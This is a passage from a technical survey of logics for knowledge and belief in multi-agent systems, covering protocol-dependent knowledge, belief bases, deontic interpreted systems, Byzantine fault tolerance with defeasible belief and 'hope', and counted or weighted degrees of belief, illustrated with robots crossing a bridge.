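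The traffic-light example of Chakraborty and colleagues unintentionally shows how easy it is to get expectations wrong. A traveller from Switzerland wants to know whether she has reached France. In France she expects repetitions of green*·amber·red*, and elsewhere repetitions of green*·amber·red*·amber. She learns nothing from green lights alone, but if she sees green, amber, red, green, she knows that she is in France. Chakraborty and colleagues also claim that she would know she is not in France if she saw the other pattern, but this does not follow from their expressions. Because red* can stand for zero red lights, a single amber light is a complete French cycle, so every sequence that is possible elsewhere is also possible in France. With these expectations, the traveller can never find out that she is not in France. Requiring at least one red light in each French cycle would solve the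 problem.

### What an agent knows if everyone follows the protocol

An agent may also assume that everyone follows a particular protocol. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols Using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues, 2019) defines what such an agent knows in the gossip problem, a standard model of information sharing in networks. Each agent starts with one secret, and the goal is for everyone to learn all the secrets through telephone calls. In a call, two agents exchange all the secrets and telephone numbers they have. The other agents notice that a call takes place but not who is talking. Under the protocol Learn New Secrets (LNS), agents may call only those whose secret they do not yet have.

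The formula K_a^P φ means that agent a knows φ, assuming it is common knowledge that everyone follows protocol P. It is true if φ holds after every sequence of calls that P permits and that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one. If P permits every call, K_a^P is ordinary knowledge.

Suppose agents b, c and d have each other's numbers, and the first two calls take place without a. Under LNS the same two agents never talk twice, so one of the three must have taken part in both calls and now has all three secrets. Given LNS, a therefore knows that some agent has all three. If any call were allowed, a would not know that, because the same two agents might have talked twice.

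Agents can use such knowledge to avoid dead ends. In the paper's main example, a has b's number, and b and c have each other's. If a calls b first, everyone learns all the secrets, whatever calls follow. If b and c talk first, a can only call b, who passes on c's secret. LNS then forbids a from calling c, so c never learns a's secret. A stricter protocol avoids this by making b and c wait for a call from someone else. Under this protocol, every agent knows from the start that all of them will learn every secret.

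More generally, a designer can make an agent's permission to call depend on what the agent knows given LNS, but not on what it knows given the new protocol, because the definition would be circular. Several such protocols do better than LNS, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a network of six agents to prove that no way of making LNS stricter succeeds on every network.

Protocol-dependent knowledge works as long as everyone follows the protocol, but it does not describe what agents wrongly believe once someone breaks it. Suppose b and c break LNS by calling each other twice. Agent a notices two calls, just as it would if everyone had followed the rules. If it relies on LNS, it should conclude, wrongly, that someone now has all three secrets. But the definition compares only permitted sequences, so after a forbidden call it links the actual sequence to no sequence at all. Every statement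 of the form K_a^P φ is then true, even if φ is a contradiction. The same happens for every other agent, including those who noticed nothing unusual. To obtain a's false belief, the definition would have to link the forbidden sequence to the permitted ones that look the same to a.

### Belief bases

de Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, use a different starting point: a belief base, which is a set of formulas that an agent stores. A state consists of one base for each agent and a list of the basic facts that are true. An agent explicitly believes a formula if the formula is in its base. At a given state, the agent considers possible exactly those states that satisfy every formula in its base, and it implicitly believes whatever holds in all of them. In an interpreted system, a local state can be anything at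 all. Here it is a concrete list of sentences, and the checker computes from that list what the agent considers possible.

The language has no temporal operators, so the bridge example has to use facts with times attached. Suppose robot 1 stores "robot 2 is off the bridge at time 1" and "robot 2 is off the bridge at time 2". It explicitly believes each sentence and implicitly believes that robot 2 will be off the bridge at both times. Robot 2 gets onto the bridge in all three runs, r1, r2 and r3, so this implicit belief is false in each of them, and no ranking of the runs could give it to robot 1.

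A model also has a context, the set of states compatible with what the agents jointly take for granted. An agent considers a state possible only if it is in the context, but the actual state can lie outside it. Suppose both robots take it for granted that nobody enters the bridge early. The designer excludes every state with an early entry from the context, and the robots then implicitly believe that nobody will enter early, although neither stores a sentence about it. Removing r3 from the model would give them the same belief, but a context lets the designer keep r3 in the model as what actually happens.

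These beliefs obey axiom K but not necessarily D, 4 or 5. For example, robot 1 need not believe that it believes what it stores, because its base may contain different sentences in other states it considers possible. De Lima and colleagues leave agents with insight into their own beliefs to future work.

An agent *only believes* φ if φ is true in every state it considers possible and false in every other state of the context, so that φ describes its beliefs completely. If robot 1 stores just the sentence "robot 2 is off the bridge at time 1", it also believes "robot 2 is off the bridge at time 1 or it is raining". It does not *only believe* the longer sentence, because that sentence is also true in states robot 1 has ruled out, where it is raining and robot 2 is on the bridge at time 1.

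The paper's example is a committee with three members and three candidates, each numbered 1 to 3. Each member must vote for exactly one candidate, but may not vote for the candidate with the same number, who is their co-author. Candidates get an interview if they receive at least one vote. The votes are secret, but everyone learns that candidates 2 and 3 will get interviews and candidate 1 will not.

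Member 1 voted for candidate 2. Member 3 cannot have voted for candidate 3, so member 1 concludes that member 2 did. Member 3 must have voted for candidate 2, because candidate 1 received no votes. Member 1 can therefore work out every vote. Members 2 and 3 can work out each other's votes in the same way, but they cannot tell whether member 1 voted for candidate 2 or candidate 3. The model checker confirms that member 1 only believes the complete list of votes, and members 2 and 3 only believe the list with this one gap. A single formula covers everything members 2 and 3 must not have found out, so the designer does not have to list it all.

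In a second version, member 1 also stores the fact that member 2 stores the rules and the results. Member 1 then believes that member 2 can work out everything except member 1's vote. But member 1 does not believe that this is all member 2 believes, since member 2 might have stored something else.

To check such formulas, the designer gives each agent a finite vocabulary of sentences that its base might contain. The program uses all the states that fit these vocabularies as the context. This context always includes the actual state, so the program can handle false sentences in an agent's base but not a false context, although the definitions allow both. The program translates the question into a quantified Boolean formula, which has true-or-false variables and the quantifiers "for all values" and "for some values". Each belief inside another belief adds a quantifier over a new copy of the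 variables. The program then converts the formula into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of all the ways to make it true. Checking the original belief formulas is PSPACE-complete, like model checking for public observation logic.

De Lima and colleagues measured the running time on an ordinary laptop, with as many candidates as committee members:

| Members | States, first version | Time in seconds | States, second version | Time in seconds |
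|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2^309 | 0.076 | 2^408 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 2^1245 | 0.026 | 2^1550 | 0.334 |
| 7 | 2^3213 | 0.066 | 2^3892 | 17.588 |
| 8 | 2^4704 | 0.101 | 2^5648 | 90.809 |
| 10 | 2^8940 | 0.248 | 2^10600 | no result |

A program that went through the states one by one could not solve the smallest case within ten minutes, so the translation makes checking much faster. But the formulas are true only for committees of three, and a single state in which a belief's content is false is enough to refute the belief. The times for larger committees therefore measure how quickly the program refutes false claims. In the first version, confirming the true formula for three members took longer than refuting the false one for seven. Beliefs about beliefs also take a long time to check, as the second version shows.

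Learning is simple to model in this framework. When an agent learns something in private, the program adds a sentence to that agent's base only. If members 2 and 3 each learn in private how member 1 voted, all three members only believe the complete list. The problem stays in PSPACE with these operations. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2025) have since added attitudes such as preference and motivation to belief bases and checked them by the same kind of translation.

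### Planning in alternative realities

Belief bases separate what an agent believes from what is true, but do not determine what the agent should do. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) asks whether an agent can still choose good actions based on a partly wrong picture of its surroundings.

The designer starts with a design-time world, a transition graph that is treated as true during design. An alternative reality is another transition graph, whose rules may differ from the true ones in any way, together with the states the agent thinks it may currently be in. A belief is a set of alternative realities, and it need not include the design-time world. Each reality is a game against an environment that may be adversarial, and the agent's goals are temporal formulas ranked by priority. A belief formation function assigns a belief to each history of observations,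 given the agent's current knowledge base. The knowledge base contains statements that the designer or a trusted source has told the agent to accept.

In Rakow's example, a car approaches a junction and wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Its first priority is never to collide, and its second is to make the turn eventually. If the oncoming car is fast, it will already have passed the junction, so the turn is safe. If it is slow, turning causes a collision. The first car cannot observe whether the other is fast or slow, but it correctly believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its colour sensor confuses red and blue at a distance but works correctly close up.

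Suppose the other car is blue and slow. At first the sensor reports red, so the car believes that the other car is fast and plans to drive one step forward and then turn. After that step the sensor reports blue. The car now believes that the other car is slow and has been from the start, so it drives straight on. The initial mistake does no harm because both plans begin with the same step.

Rakow calls a system autonomous-decisive if it meets two conditions. First, it always chooses an action that belongs to a best strategy in every reality it believes possible, and this action is the same for all the states it thinks it may be in. Second, in the design-time world, it does at least as well as any strategy that uses its observations directly.

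A system can succeed without meeting these conditions. Suppose the sensor always swaps the colours and the car always trusts it. An engineer could program the car to turn whenever it believes that the other car is slow. The car would then always do the right thing, even though it would believe that every turn would end in a collision. A car that is unsure of its starting position may be unable to decide, because turning is best in one reality and driving on is best in the other. An engineer who knows the starting position could solve this with a fixed rule, but the car would then be following the engineer's decision.

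Rakow proves that a program can decide whether some belief formation function makes the system autonomous-decisive and achieves its goals up to a given priority. To find which actions each belief allowed by the designer justifies, the program joins the belief's realities into one graph and finds the best result that a strategy can guarantee there. It then forces each action at the current states and checks whether a strategy can still guarantee that result. In the design-time world, the program keeps only the steps justified by an allowed belief that also satisfies the knowledge base. Finally, it looks for a strategy that wins using the agent's observations. If it finds one, it constructs the belief formation function by assigning to each history a belief that justifies the strategy's next action.

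The program selects beliefs for the actions they justify, so a successful result does not show that the beliefs are true. For the car whose sensor always swaps the colours, the program might return a function that makes the car believe "fast" whenever the sensor reports blue. This belief is true, but a false belief about the length of the road would be equally acceptable if it justified the same action. A designer who wants the beliefs to follow the evidence has to add this requirement to the knowledge base, for instance that beliefs agree with the last two observations.

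### When no possibility fits the observation

The four constructions differ in what the designer has to provide and in the mistakes they can represent.

| Construction | What the designer provides | Mistakes that an agent can make |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation models | States, expected observations, and what each agent can distinguish | None. Agents may be ignorant of the facts or the protocol but not wrong about them |
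| Protocol-dependent knowledge | The initial network and a protocol | None while everyone follows the protocol, and no meaningful beliefs afterwards |
| Belief bases | Each agent's stored sentences and a context | Any false belief about facts or about other agents' beliefs, whether private or shared |
| Alternative realities | A true world, goals, observations, knowledge bases and a finite list of allowed beliefs | Wrong rules, a wrong past or a wrong current state, as far as the list includes them |

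They also differ in what happens when an agent observes something it thought impossible. Suppose robot 1's description of the bridge allows no early entry, but robot 2 enters at time 1.

If no state in an expectation model allows an early entry, observing one removes every state and leaves none in which to evaluate a formula. The designer could keep the state in which robot 2 is faulty and use a belief relation under which robot 1 considers only the sound state possible. Robot 1 can then be wrong, but observing an early entry removes the only state it considered possible. It then believes every formula, including contradictions, which violates axiom D. A plausibility order avoids this only if it ranks at least one run with an early entry.

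With belief bases, robot 1 adds "robot 2 is on the bridge at time 1" to a base that already contains its negation. No state satisfies both sentences, so robot 1 implicitly believes everything. But its explicit beliefs are still a short list, so a program could find the two conflicting sentences and delete one. The framework has no rule for choosing which to delete.

Alternative realities handle a wrong description better, because the belief formation function returns a belief for every history that can occur in the design-time world. The function can replace the agent's whole belief at once, as it does when the car first sees the other car's true colour. If the design-time world has no early entry, the function is undefined for any history that contains one. Rakow leaves to future work how far the real surroundings may differ from the design-time world before the system can no longer decide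 for itself.

*Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning About Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh and Khemani, 2020) models agents that are wrong about who else is in the system, such as rescue vehicles that do not know that another vehicle has joined. It treats an agent with no possible states differently, as absent from the system. Agent i is certain that agent j is present if j has at least one possible state in every state that i considers possible. The models can therefore represent lies about who exists, but they cannot distinguish an absent agent from one whose observations have ruled out everything it believed.

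None of these ways of recovering would prevent the accident on the bridge, because robot 1 observes nothing that contradicts its description until the collision. The designer therefore has to find the error before the robots run, by comparing robot 1's description with a fuller one that includes early entries.

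## Beliefs that depend on other agents working correctly

Once the designer's model includes early entries, robot 1 no longer knows at time 0 that the crossing is safe, but it still has to decide whether to drive on. It does know that there will be no collision if robot 2 is sound. Many agents in real systems are in the same position, because they rely on others that usually work but can fail.

### Correct and incorrect states

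In *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into green states, which comply with the agent's specification, and red states, which violate it. They call the model a deontic interpreted system, after deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The formula O_i φ is true if φ holds in every global state in which agent i's local state is green. It means "whenever i works correctly, φ holds", not that i ought to bring φ about. Since the definition doesn't refer to the actual state, O_i φ has the same truth value in every state of a system.

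A second operator, K̂_i^j, takes into account what agent i can observe. K̂_i^j φ means that i knows φ on the assumption that agent j works correctly. It is true if φ holds in every global state that i cannot distinguish from the actual one and in which j's local state is green. If g_j stands for "j's local state is green", K̂_i^j φ is equivalent to K_i(g_j → φ).

For the bridge, the formula is K_1(sound_2 → G(no collision)), where sound_2 means that robot 2 is sound. At time 0 robot 1 considers all three runs possible. Robot 2 is sound only in r1, where no collision happens, so the formula is true at time 0 in every run, even in r3, where the robots are about to collide. A similar formula, O_2 K_1 G(no collision), means that whenever robot 2 is sound, robot 1 knows there will be no collision. This formula is false because robot 1 does not know this at time 0, even in r1.

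The bridge example also shows a limit of colouring local states. Robot 2's local state contains only the time and its own position, so at time 0 it is the same whether robot 2 is sound or faulty. If the designer colours only "on the bridge at time 1" red, robot 2 is still green at time 0 in r3, and K̂_1^2 G(no collision) is false. Adding robot 2's soundness to its local state would solve this, but robot 2 would then know whether it is sound. The alternative is to label whole runs as correct or faulty, which Lomuscio and Sergot mention but do not develop. The atom sound_2 labels runs in this way, because it is part of the environment's state and never changes during a run.

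Knowledge under an assumption can also become vacuous, when the agent knows that the assumption is false. At time 1 in r3, robot 1 sees robot 2 on the bridge and knows that robot 2 is faulty. Robot 2 is not sound at any point that robot 1 still considers possible, so K_1(sound_2 → φ) is true for every φ, including "there is no collision". This is why the operator satisfies neither axiom T nor axiom D, although it satisfies K, 4 and 5. A designer who uses the operator should also check that the agent still considers the assumption possible. The designer can decide separately how far to rely on the assumption, using a plausibility ranking.

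### Bit transmission with a faulty receiver

In the bit transmission problem, a standard example in distributed computing, a sender tries to convey one bit to a receiver. The channel may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and from then on it sends acknowledgements. If both follow this protocol, a sender that gets an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit.

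Raimondi and Lomuscio, in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, checked what remains of this when the receiver can be faulty. (OBDDs are ordered binary decision diagrams, the same kind of compact graph that the program for belief bases uses.) Their model has three agents, since the channel counts as one:

- The sender has four local states, which record the value of the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived.
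- The channel has four local states, which record who sent a message in the last round. In each round it lets through messages in both directions, in one direction only, or in neither.
- The receiver has three green states: no bit yet, received 0, and received 1. Its red states record that it has broken its protocol at some point in the past.

They considered two faults separately. A receiver with the first fault may fail to send acknowledgements. A receiver with the second may acknowledge a bit that it has not received. For each they checked two formulas, in which S is the sender, R is the receiver, and "ack" means that the sender has received an acknowledgement:

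- Plain knowledge: AG(ack → K_S(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)))
- Knowledge on an assumption: AG(ack → K̂_S^R(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)))

| Receiver's fault | Plain knowledge | Knowledge assuming that the receiver works correctly |
|---|---|---|
| May fail to acknowledge | holds | holds |
| May acknowledge without having the bit | fails | holds |

The first fault can keep the sender waiting, but any acknowledgement that arrives comes from a receiver that has the bit. With the second fault, the sender cannot rule out that the receiver has sent a false acknowledgement and still does not have the bit. The assumption excludes this case because a receiver that has sent a false acknowledgement is in a red state.

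The receiver has to stay red afterwards. If it could return to the green state "no bit yet", the sender might hold an acknowledgement from a receiver that is now green but has never had the bit, and the second formula would fail too. The designer's colouring therefore has to record past faults as well as present ones.

The check took about 0.05 seconds on a 1.2 GHz processor, for a model with roughly 2,000 combinations of local states and actions. As printed, the protocol for the second fault allows no acknowledgement before the bit arrives, which would make the fault impossible and the first formula true. This is presumably a misprint, because the reported results match the fault as Raimondi and Lomuscio describe it in words.

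A designer can also change which agent the sender has to rely on. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, add a controller that monitors the channel and blocks false acknowledgements. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, on the assumption that the controller works correctly. This is an improvement if the controller is simpler or better protected than the receiver.

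### The brain in a vat

In these examples the designer lists each possible fault, and the sender never misperceives anything. Designers of critical systems often allow for worse faults by assuming Byzantine agents, which may do anything. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) extends interpreted systems to cover them. A Byzantine agent may break its protocol, send any message, record events that never happened, and misremember its own actions. In the model, the environment causes all of this and writes false entries into the agent's local state, where they look just like true ones. At most f agents become faulty in any run.

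In such a system, no agent can ever know that a particular event occurred. The proof turns an old philosophical thought experiment, in which a brain in a vat receives artificial signals and takes them for the world, into the construction of a run:

1. Take any agent i at any point of any run r, and suppose that i's local state contains a record of event o.
2. Construct a second run in which i is faulty from the start. The environment gives i the same entries as in r, in the same order, but none of the recorded events takes place.
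3. Keep all the other agents inactive in the second run. In an asynchronous system there is no limit on how long a step or a message may take, so this is only a delay and does not make anyone faulty.
4. The second run has one faulty agent, so it belongs to the system if f is at least 1.
5. Agent i has the same local state in both runs, and o does not occur in the second. So i does not know in r that o occurred.

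Agent i is faulty in the second run, so it also never knows that it is correct, even if every agent in r is correct. The argument above relies on delays, but *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) states that the result also holds for synchronous systems. The result requires that the environment can falsify everything in i's local state. If the designer can guarantee that part of an agent's memory is tamper-proof, the second run may not exist.

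In the original bridge example, robot 1 knows at time 1 in run r3 that robot 2 is on the bridge, because robot 1's sensor never fails. If robot 1 could be Byzantine, there would be another run in which the bridge is empty but robot 1 seems to see robot 2 on it, so robot 1 would no longer know that robot 2 is there.

The result is awkward because of Yoram Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions Principle: if φ must be true for agent i to perform an action, then i must know φ when it does so. For example, a robot that may sound an alarm only after a collision must know that a collision has happened. No agent in a Byzantine system could follow this rule, yet engineers build Byzantine systems that react to events reliably. The conflict disappears because the rule only has to apply to agents that are working correctly.

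### Defeasible belief and hope

Moses proposed in 1988 to make knowledge conditional on the agent's own correctness, and he and Yoav Shoham later axiomatised the result as "belief as defeasible knowledge". Agent i defeasibly believes φ if K_i(correct_i → φ) is true, where correct_i means that i has not been faulty so far. φ need not hold in the brain-in-a-vat run, because i is faulty in it. If a correct agent defeasibly believes φ, then φ is true, because φ holds at every point the agent considers possible and where it is correct, including the actual one. A faulty agent's defeasible beliefs may be false, but a designer can't rely on a faulty agent to follow its protocol anyway. The designer can therefore replace "sound the alarm if you know there has been a collision" with "sound the alarm if you defeasibly believe it".

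Defeasible belief looks like Lomuscio and Sergot's operator K̂_i^j with i in both places, but it can't be defined with their green and red states. An agent's colour depends only on its local state, so the agent always knows its own colour. K̂_i^i φ is therefore equivalent to K_i φ in a green state and true for every φ in a red state. Defeasible belief differs from knowledge only because correct_i depends on facts outside i's local state.

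Defeasible belief obeys axioms K, 4 and 5 and two more:

- correct_i → (K_i(correct_i → φ) → φ): the defeasible beliefs of a correct agent are true.
- K_i(correct_i → correct_i): every agent defeasibly believes that it is correct.

The second is also true of faulty agents, purely because of the definition, so an agent's belief that it is working correctly is no evidence that it is.

Messages need a further concept. Suppose agent i receives the message φ from agent j. If j is correct, it defeasibly believed φ when it sent the message, because its protocol requires that. If j is faulty, it may have sent φ whatever it believed. So i cannot conclude that j defeasibly believes φ. It can conclude only that j does so *if j is correct*:

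H_j φ = correct_j → K_j(correct_j → φ)

This is called hope, and Kuznets argues that a message from a possibly Byzantine sender carries exactly this information. Even so, agent i believes H_j φ only defeasibly, because i may have registered a message that it never received.

| Attitude | Formula | If agent i is correct | If agent i is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | K_i φ | φ is true | φ is true |
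| Defeasible belief | K_i(correct_i → φ) | φ is true | φ may be false |
| Hope | correct_i → K_i(correct_i → φ) | same as defeasible belief, so φ is true | true for every φ, so it carries no information |

Knowledge implies defeasible belief, and defeasible belief implies hope. The name "hope" can be misleading because a faulty agent hopes everything in this sense, whatever its local state.

Krisztina Fruzsa's first axioms for hope were K, 4 and 5, plus three about correctness. A correct agent's hopes are true, correct_i → (H_i φ → φ). Every agent hopes that it is correct, H_i correct_i. A faulty agent hopes everything, ¬correct_i → H_i φ. In an ordinary modal logic, any formula can replace an atom in an axiom, but these axioms have the technical drawback that correct_i can't be replaced this way. Replacing it with an arbitrary φ in H_i correct_i would give H_i φ for every φ, and messages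 would become worthless.

A later version avoids this by defining correctness through hope. With ⊥ for a contradiction, correct_i becomes ¬H_i ⊥: an agent is correct if it does not hope a contradiction. Putting this into the definition of hope gives a principle that links hope to knowledge without a separate atom for correctness:

H_i φ ↔ (¬H_i ⊥ → K_i(¬H_i ⊥ → φ))

In a model, each agent has one relation for knowledge and another for hope. The hope relation links two points only if the agent cannot tell them apart and is correct at both. Knowledge and hope both use ordinary accessibility relations, so existing model checkers and theorem provers for modal logic can work with them.

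Under hope, a faulty sender's message carries no information, which is sometimes too pessimistic. Kuznets illustrates this with a puzzle by Raymond Smullyan about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Islander a says of a and b, "At least one of us is a knave." If a were a knave, the statement would be false, so both would be knights, which is impossible. So a is a knight and b is a knave. The listener can work this out because it knows how a knave's statements relate to the truth. Kuznets's creed operator generalises hope by recording, for each type the sender might belong to, what must be the case for a sender of that type to send the message. Reasoning about liars who choose their lies to achieve a goal also requires a model of their strategy.

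### Chains of hope

If at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 different agents hope φ, then φ is true, because at least one of those f + 1 agents is correct and the hopes of correct agents are true. An agent that receives φ directly from f + 1 others can therefore defeasibly believe φ. The agent could have imagined the messages only if it were faulty, and defeasible belief excludes that case.

Information often arrives through intermediaries. Suppose a control centre far from the bridge needs to know whether there has been a collision, and at most one device in the system is faulty (f = 1). Camera a reports a collision to relay b, and b reports to the centre that a has done so. The centre then defeasibly believes H_b H_a(collision), which implies that there has been a collision if a and b are both correct, but not if either is faulty. The centre therefore needs the same report through a second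 chain, from camera c through relay d. Because the two chains have no device in common, at least one of them consists entirely of correct devices, so the centre can defeasibly believe that there has been a collision.

If c's report also went through b, the centre would again receive two reports, but a faulty b could have invented both. So the centre has to count disjoint chains, which share no agents, instead of messages. The statement must also be one that cannot become false while the messages are on their way, such as "there has been a collision" but not "the bridge is clear".

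*A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) proves the general theorem that sufficiently many disjoint chains lead to defeasible belief. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, give the number as f + 1. An agent can check the condition from its own record of messages. It only has to consider chains in which no agent appears twice, which excludes the infinitely many chains that could arise if messages went round in circles.

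An agent can sometimes manage with fewer disjoint chains. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correct agent can hope that an event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to the agent through agents that were all still correct when they passed the information on. Because the agent doesn't know who is faulty, such a chain must exist in every run that it cannot tell from the actual one. So if there have been no faults so far, some chain must remain whichever f other agents one removes. In a fixed network, Menger's theorem from graph theory would then guarantee f + 1 disjoint chains, and the two conditions would coincide. But Kuznets and colleagues point out that one cannot rely on this theorem when agents send messages at different times.

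In Kuznets and colleagues' example of the gap between the two conditions, f = 2 and two investigators each send a report to a decision-maker through three aides. One aide of each investigator is faulty, so the decision-maker receives four identical true reports and two false ones. Every chain passes through one of the two investigators, so at most two chains are disjoint, but the theorem requires three. Both investigators might instead be faulty and all the aides honest. The designer may be able to write the protocol so that honest aides would behave differently in that case, which would let the decision-maker rule it out and accept the four matching reports. Whether an agent can form a belief therefore depends on the protocol as well as the network.

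A defeasible belief about an event is also not always enough for coordination. Rincon Galeana and Schmid study a problem called firing rebels with relay, which has three requirements:

- If sufficiently many agents observe a start signal, all correct agents eventually fire.
- A correct agent fires only if some correct agent observed the signal.
- If one correct agent fires, all correct agents eventually fire.

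An agent that learns of the signal through f + 1 disjoint chains can meet the second requirement. To meet the third, it also needs reason to expect that all the other correct agents will eventually fire, and the system needs at least 3f + 1 agents.

### Detecting and repairing faults

An agent can sometimes know that it is faulty, although it can never know that it is correct. Suppose its record contains an action that its protocol did not allow at the time. Either it performed the action and broke the protocol, or it did not and the record is wrong. It is faulty in both cases, so it is faulty at every point consistent with its local state. From then on it defeasibly believes everything, including contradictions. An agent should therefore check whether it knows that it is faulty before it acts on its defeasible beliefs.

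The control centre's conclusions about other agents are weaker. If it records a message from relay b that a correct b would never send, then either b is faulty or the centre has recorded a message it never received. The centre therefore defeasibly believes that b is faulty, but does not know it.

The protocols considered so far mask faults, which means they keep correct agents from being misled but leave faulty agents as they are. In long missions, faults can accumulate until more than f agents are faulty, so engineers also use systems that detect, isolate and repair faulty agents. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) extends the logic of hope and knowledge to describe such repairs. The designer supplies a formula for each agent, and after the repair the agent is correct at exactly those points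 where its formula was true before the repair.

In the paper's introductory example, agents a and b each have a local state of 0 or 1 and see only their own. Agent a is correct when both local states are 0 but faulty when its own is 0 and b's is 1. When both are 0, a is therefore correct but does not know it. Suppose b can diagnose a's fault whenever b's local state is 1. The repair formula for a is ¬H_a ⊥ ∨ p_b, meaning that a is already correct or b's local state is 1. After the repair, a is correct in both situations, so it knows that it is correct whenever its local state is 0.

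Agent a's new knowledge depends on the designer's assumption that the repair is public and works as specified. The example has only four global states, and agent a doesn't merely imagine the repair in any of them, so the example doesn't contradict the brain-in-a-vat result, although it seems to.

The logic also covers private repairs, where other agents may be unsure what was repaired, and changes to an agent's memory, such as deleting the record of a step it carried out by mistake. Its main use is to check the specification of a repair mechanism before anyone implements it, because a correct implementation won't help if the specification restores the wrong agents or restores an agent without the information it needs to rejoin the others.

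### When the bound on faults is wrong

All the results about chains assume that at most f agents are faulty. Within that bound, the results hold even if the faulty agents collude, because the proofs allow them to behave in any way, including telling the same lie. At least one of the f + 1 disjoint chains still contains no faulty agent.

A shared flaw is more serious. If cameras a and c run the same software, one bug can make both report a collision that never happened. The centre then has two disjoint chains and forms a false belief, even though it is working correctly. A plausibility ranking that counts faults goes wrong for the same reason. More than f colluders also defeat the system, for instance when one attacker takes over several devices. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that typically no guarantees remain in that case.

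The theorems themselves remain true, but they become conditional on the bound. Suppose the designer adds runs with any number of faults to the model. After reports from f + 1 disjoint chains, the centre no longer defeasibly believes that there has been a collision, but it still knows the following:

K_centre((correct_centre ∧ at most f agents are faulty) → collision)

The designer can also replace the bound f with a more realistic assumption by listing the groups of agents that might fail together, such as all devices with the same software or the same power supply. This works because the proof uses f only to ensure that one chain is free of faults. The centre can then form a defeasible belief if, for each group on the list, at least one of its chains contains no member of that group. The chains through a and c fail this condition because the group {a, c} affects both. Adding a third chain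 that starts from a camera with different software satisfies the condition, provided that its devices do not share another flaw with the first two chains. The belief may still be wrong if agents fail together because of a flaw that nobody suspected, since the list will not account for it.

A wrong bound can also lead a correct agent to conclude that it is faulty. Suppose the designer's model assumes f = 1, but two cameras have the same bug. The centre receives reports through two disjoint chains that there was a collision by time 1, and through two other disjoint chains that there was none. In the designer's model, a correct centre could never receive such reports, since at least one chain on each side would be free of faults. The only points that fit its local state are those at which the centre is faulty and has recorded some messages that it never received. According to the model, the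 centre therefore knows that it is faulty. If its protocol is to shut down when it detects a fault of its own, the system loses a working device. With the larger model, the centre would conclude only that it is faulty or that more than one other device is.

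## Degrees of belief computed from the model

A bound on the number of faulty devices separates the faults a designer allows for from those the designer excludes, but it does not measure how likely each fault is. Neither does a plausibility order, which ranks the runs with a faulty robot 2 below r1 whether one robot in three is faulty or one in a million. Degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1, can express this difference if the designer has a way to obtain them. In *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2015) compute them from the model of the system, either by counting states or by weighting states with a Markov chain. Their logic, COGWED, combines these degrees with operators for knowledge and branching time.

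### Counting states

In COGWED, B_i^(≥x) φ means that agent i believes φ to degree at least x. The signs <, ≤, = and > can replace ≥. The counting semantics takes the global states that agent i cannot distinguish from the actual one, and defines the degree as the fraction of them in which φ holds. For a group of agents, it counts only the states that no member can rule out, so the group pools what its members can distinguish.

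For example, two agents each draw a card from a pack of N different cards and look only at their own. If agent 1 has card 1, agent 2 considers N − 1 cards possible for agent 1, so its degree of belief that agent 1 has card 1 is 1/(N − 1). Agent 1 can work this out, which gives a true formula about a belief inside knowledge: K_1 B_2^(=1/(N−1))(agent 1 has card 1). (Chen and colleagues print "less than" in place of "equals", which makes the formula false.)

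The designer supplies no weights. Chen and colleagues justify treating all states alike by the principle of indifference, which goes back to Bernoulli and Laplace. Under this principle, an agent with no information that favours one possibility over another should consider them equally likely.

The result depends on which states the designer distinguishes. At time 0 on the bridge, robot 1 cannot tell whether robot 2 is sound. In the transition graph used so far, a faulty robot 2 has a single global state at time 0, from which it may enter the bridge at time 1 or at time 2. Another designer might record from the start which of these a faulty robot will do. Both graphs contain the same three histories of movement, but the degrees differ:

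| | One faulty state at time 0 | Kind of fault fixed at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| States robot 1 considers possible | sound; faulty | sound; faulty and enters at time 2; faulty and enters at time 1 |
| Degree for AG(no collision) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Degree for "robot 2 is sound" | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the first graph, a collision is possible from the faulty state, so AG(no collision) holds in one state out of two. In the second graph, the formula also holds in the state where robot 2 is faulty and will enter at time 2. Robot 1 is therefore more confident that the crossing is safe and less confident that robot 2 is sound, although neither robot has changed. Adding any detail that robot 1 cannot observe can shift its degrees of belief in this way. If the model recorded which one of ten parts had failed in a faulty robot, robot 1's degree of belief that robot 2 is sound would fall to 1/11.

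Counting also prevents an agent from being fully certain of something false. A share of 1 means that φ holds in every state the agent cannot tell from the actual one, including the actual state itself, which is the truth condition for K_i φ. Counting therefore cannot represent the trusting robot 1, which believes without reservation that there will be no collision and is wrong in r3. A designer can represent false beliefs only by treating a high degree, say 0.9 or more, as belief.

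### Weighting states by a Markov chain

When the designer knows how often things fail, COGWED can use these rates. The model then becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the present state.

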